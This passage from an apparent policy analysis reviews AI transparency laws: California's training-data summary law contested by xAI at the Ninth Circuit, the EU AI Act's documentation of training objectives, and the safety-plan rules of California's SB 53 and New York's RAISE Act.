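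The case is now with the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, California told the court that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). xAI presented its appeal on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

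Supporters may expect too much from the summaries. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares them to ingredient labels and cites researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early image generator. But those researchers could look inside the dataset, and a high-level summary would probably not have revealed the material. Popular AI describes a similar limit for an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a range of dates to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

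### Laws on model documentation and safety plans

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering rewards. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, to keep technical documentation that describes the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". The code of practice that accompanies the Act includes a documentation form, published in July 2025, which indicates whether each entry is intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

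Developers must give the authorities the entry on what the model optimises for on request, and the authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that build on the model get information about its data and how to use it, while the public gets only a summary of the training content. Cofone and Strandburg recommend this kind of audience-specific disclosure. But under these rules a developer could describe its objective in very general terms, such as helpfulness and safety. The AI Office would then have to ask for the list of signals and their weights to find out whether users' votes could outweigh accuracy.

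California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns safety plans instead. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets, but must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incidents. A developer could probably comply with both laws without mentioning that it trains its models on users' votes.
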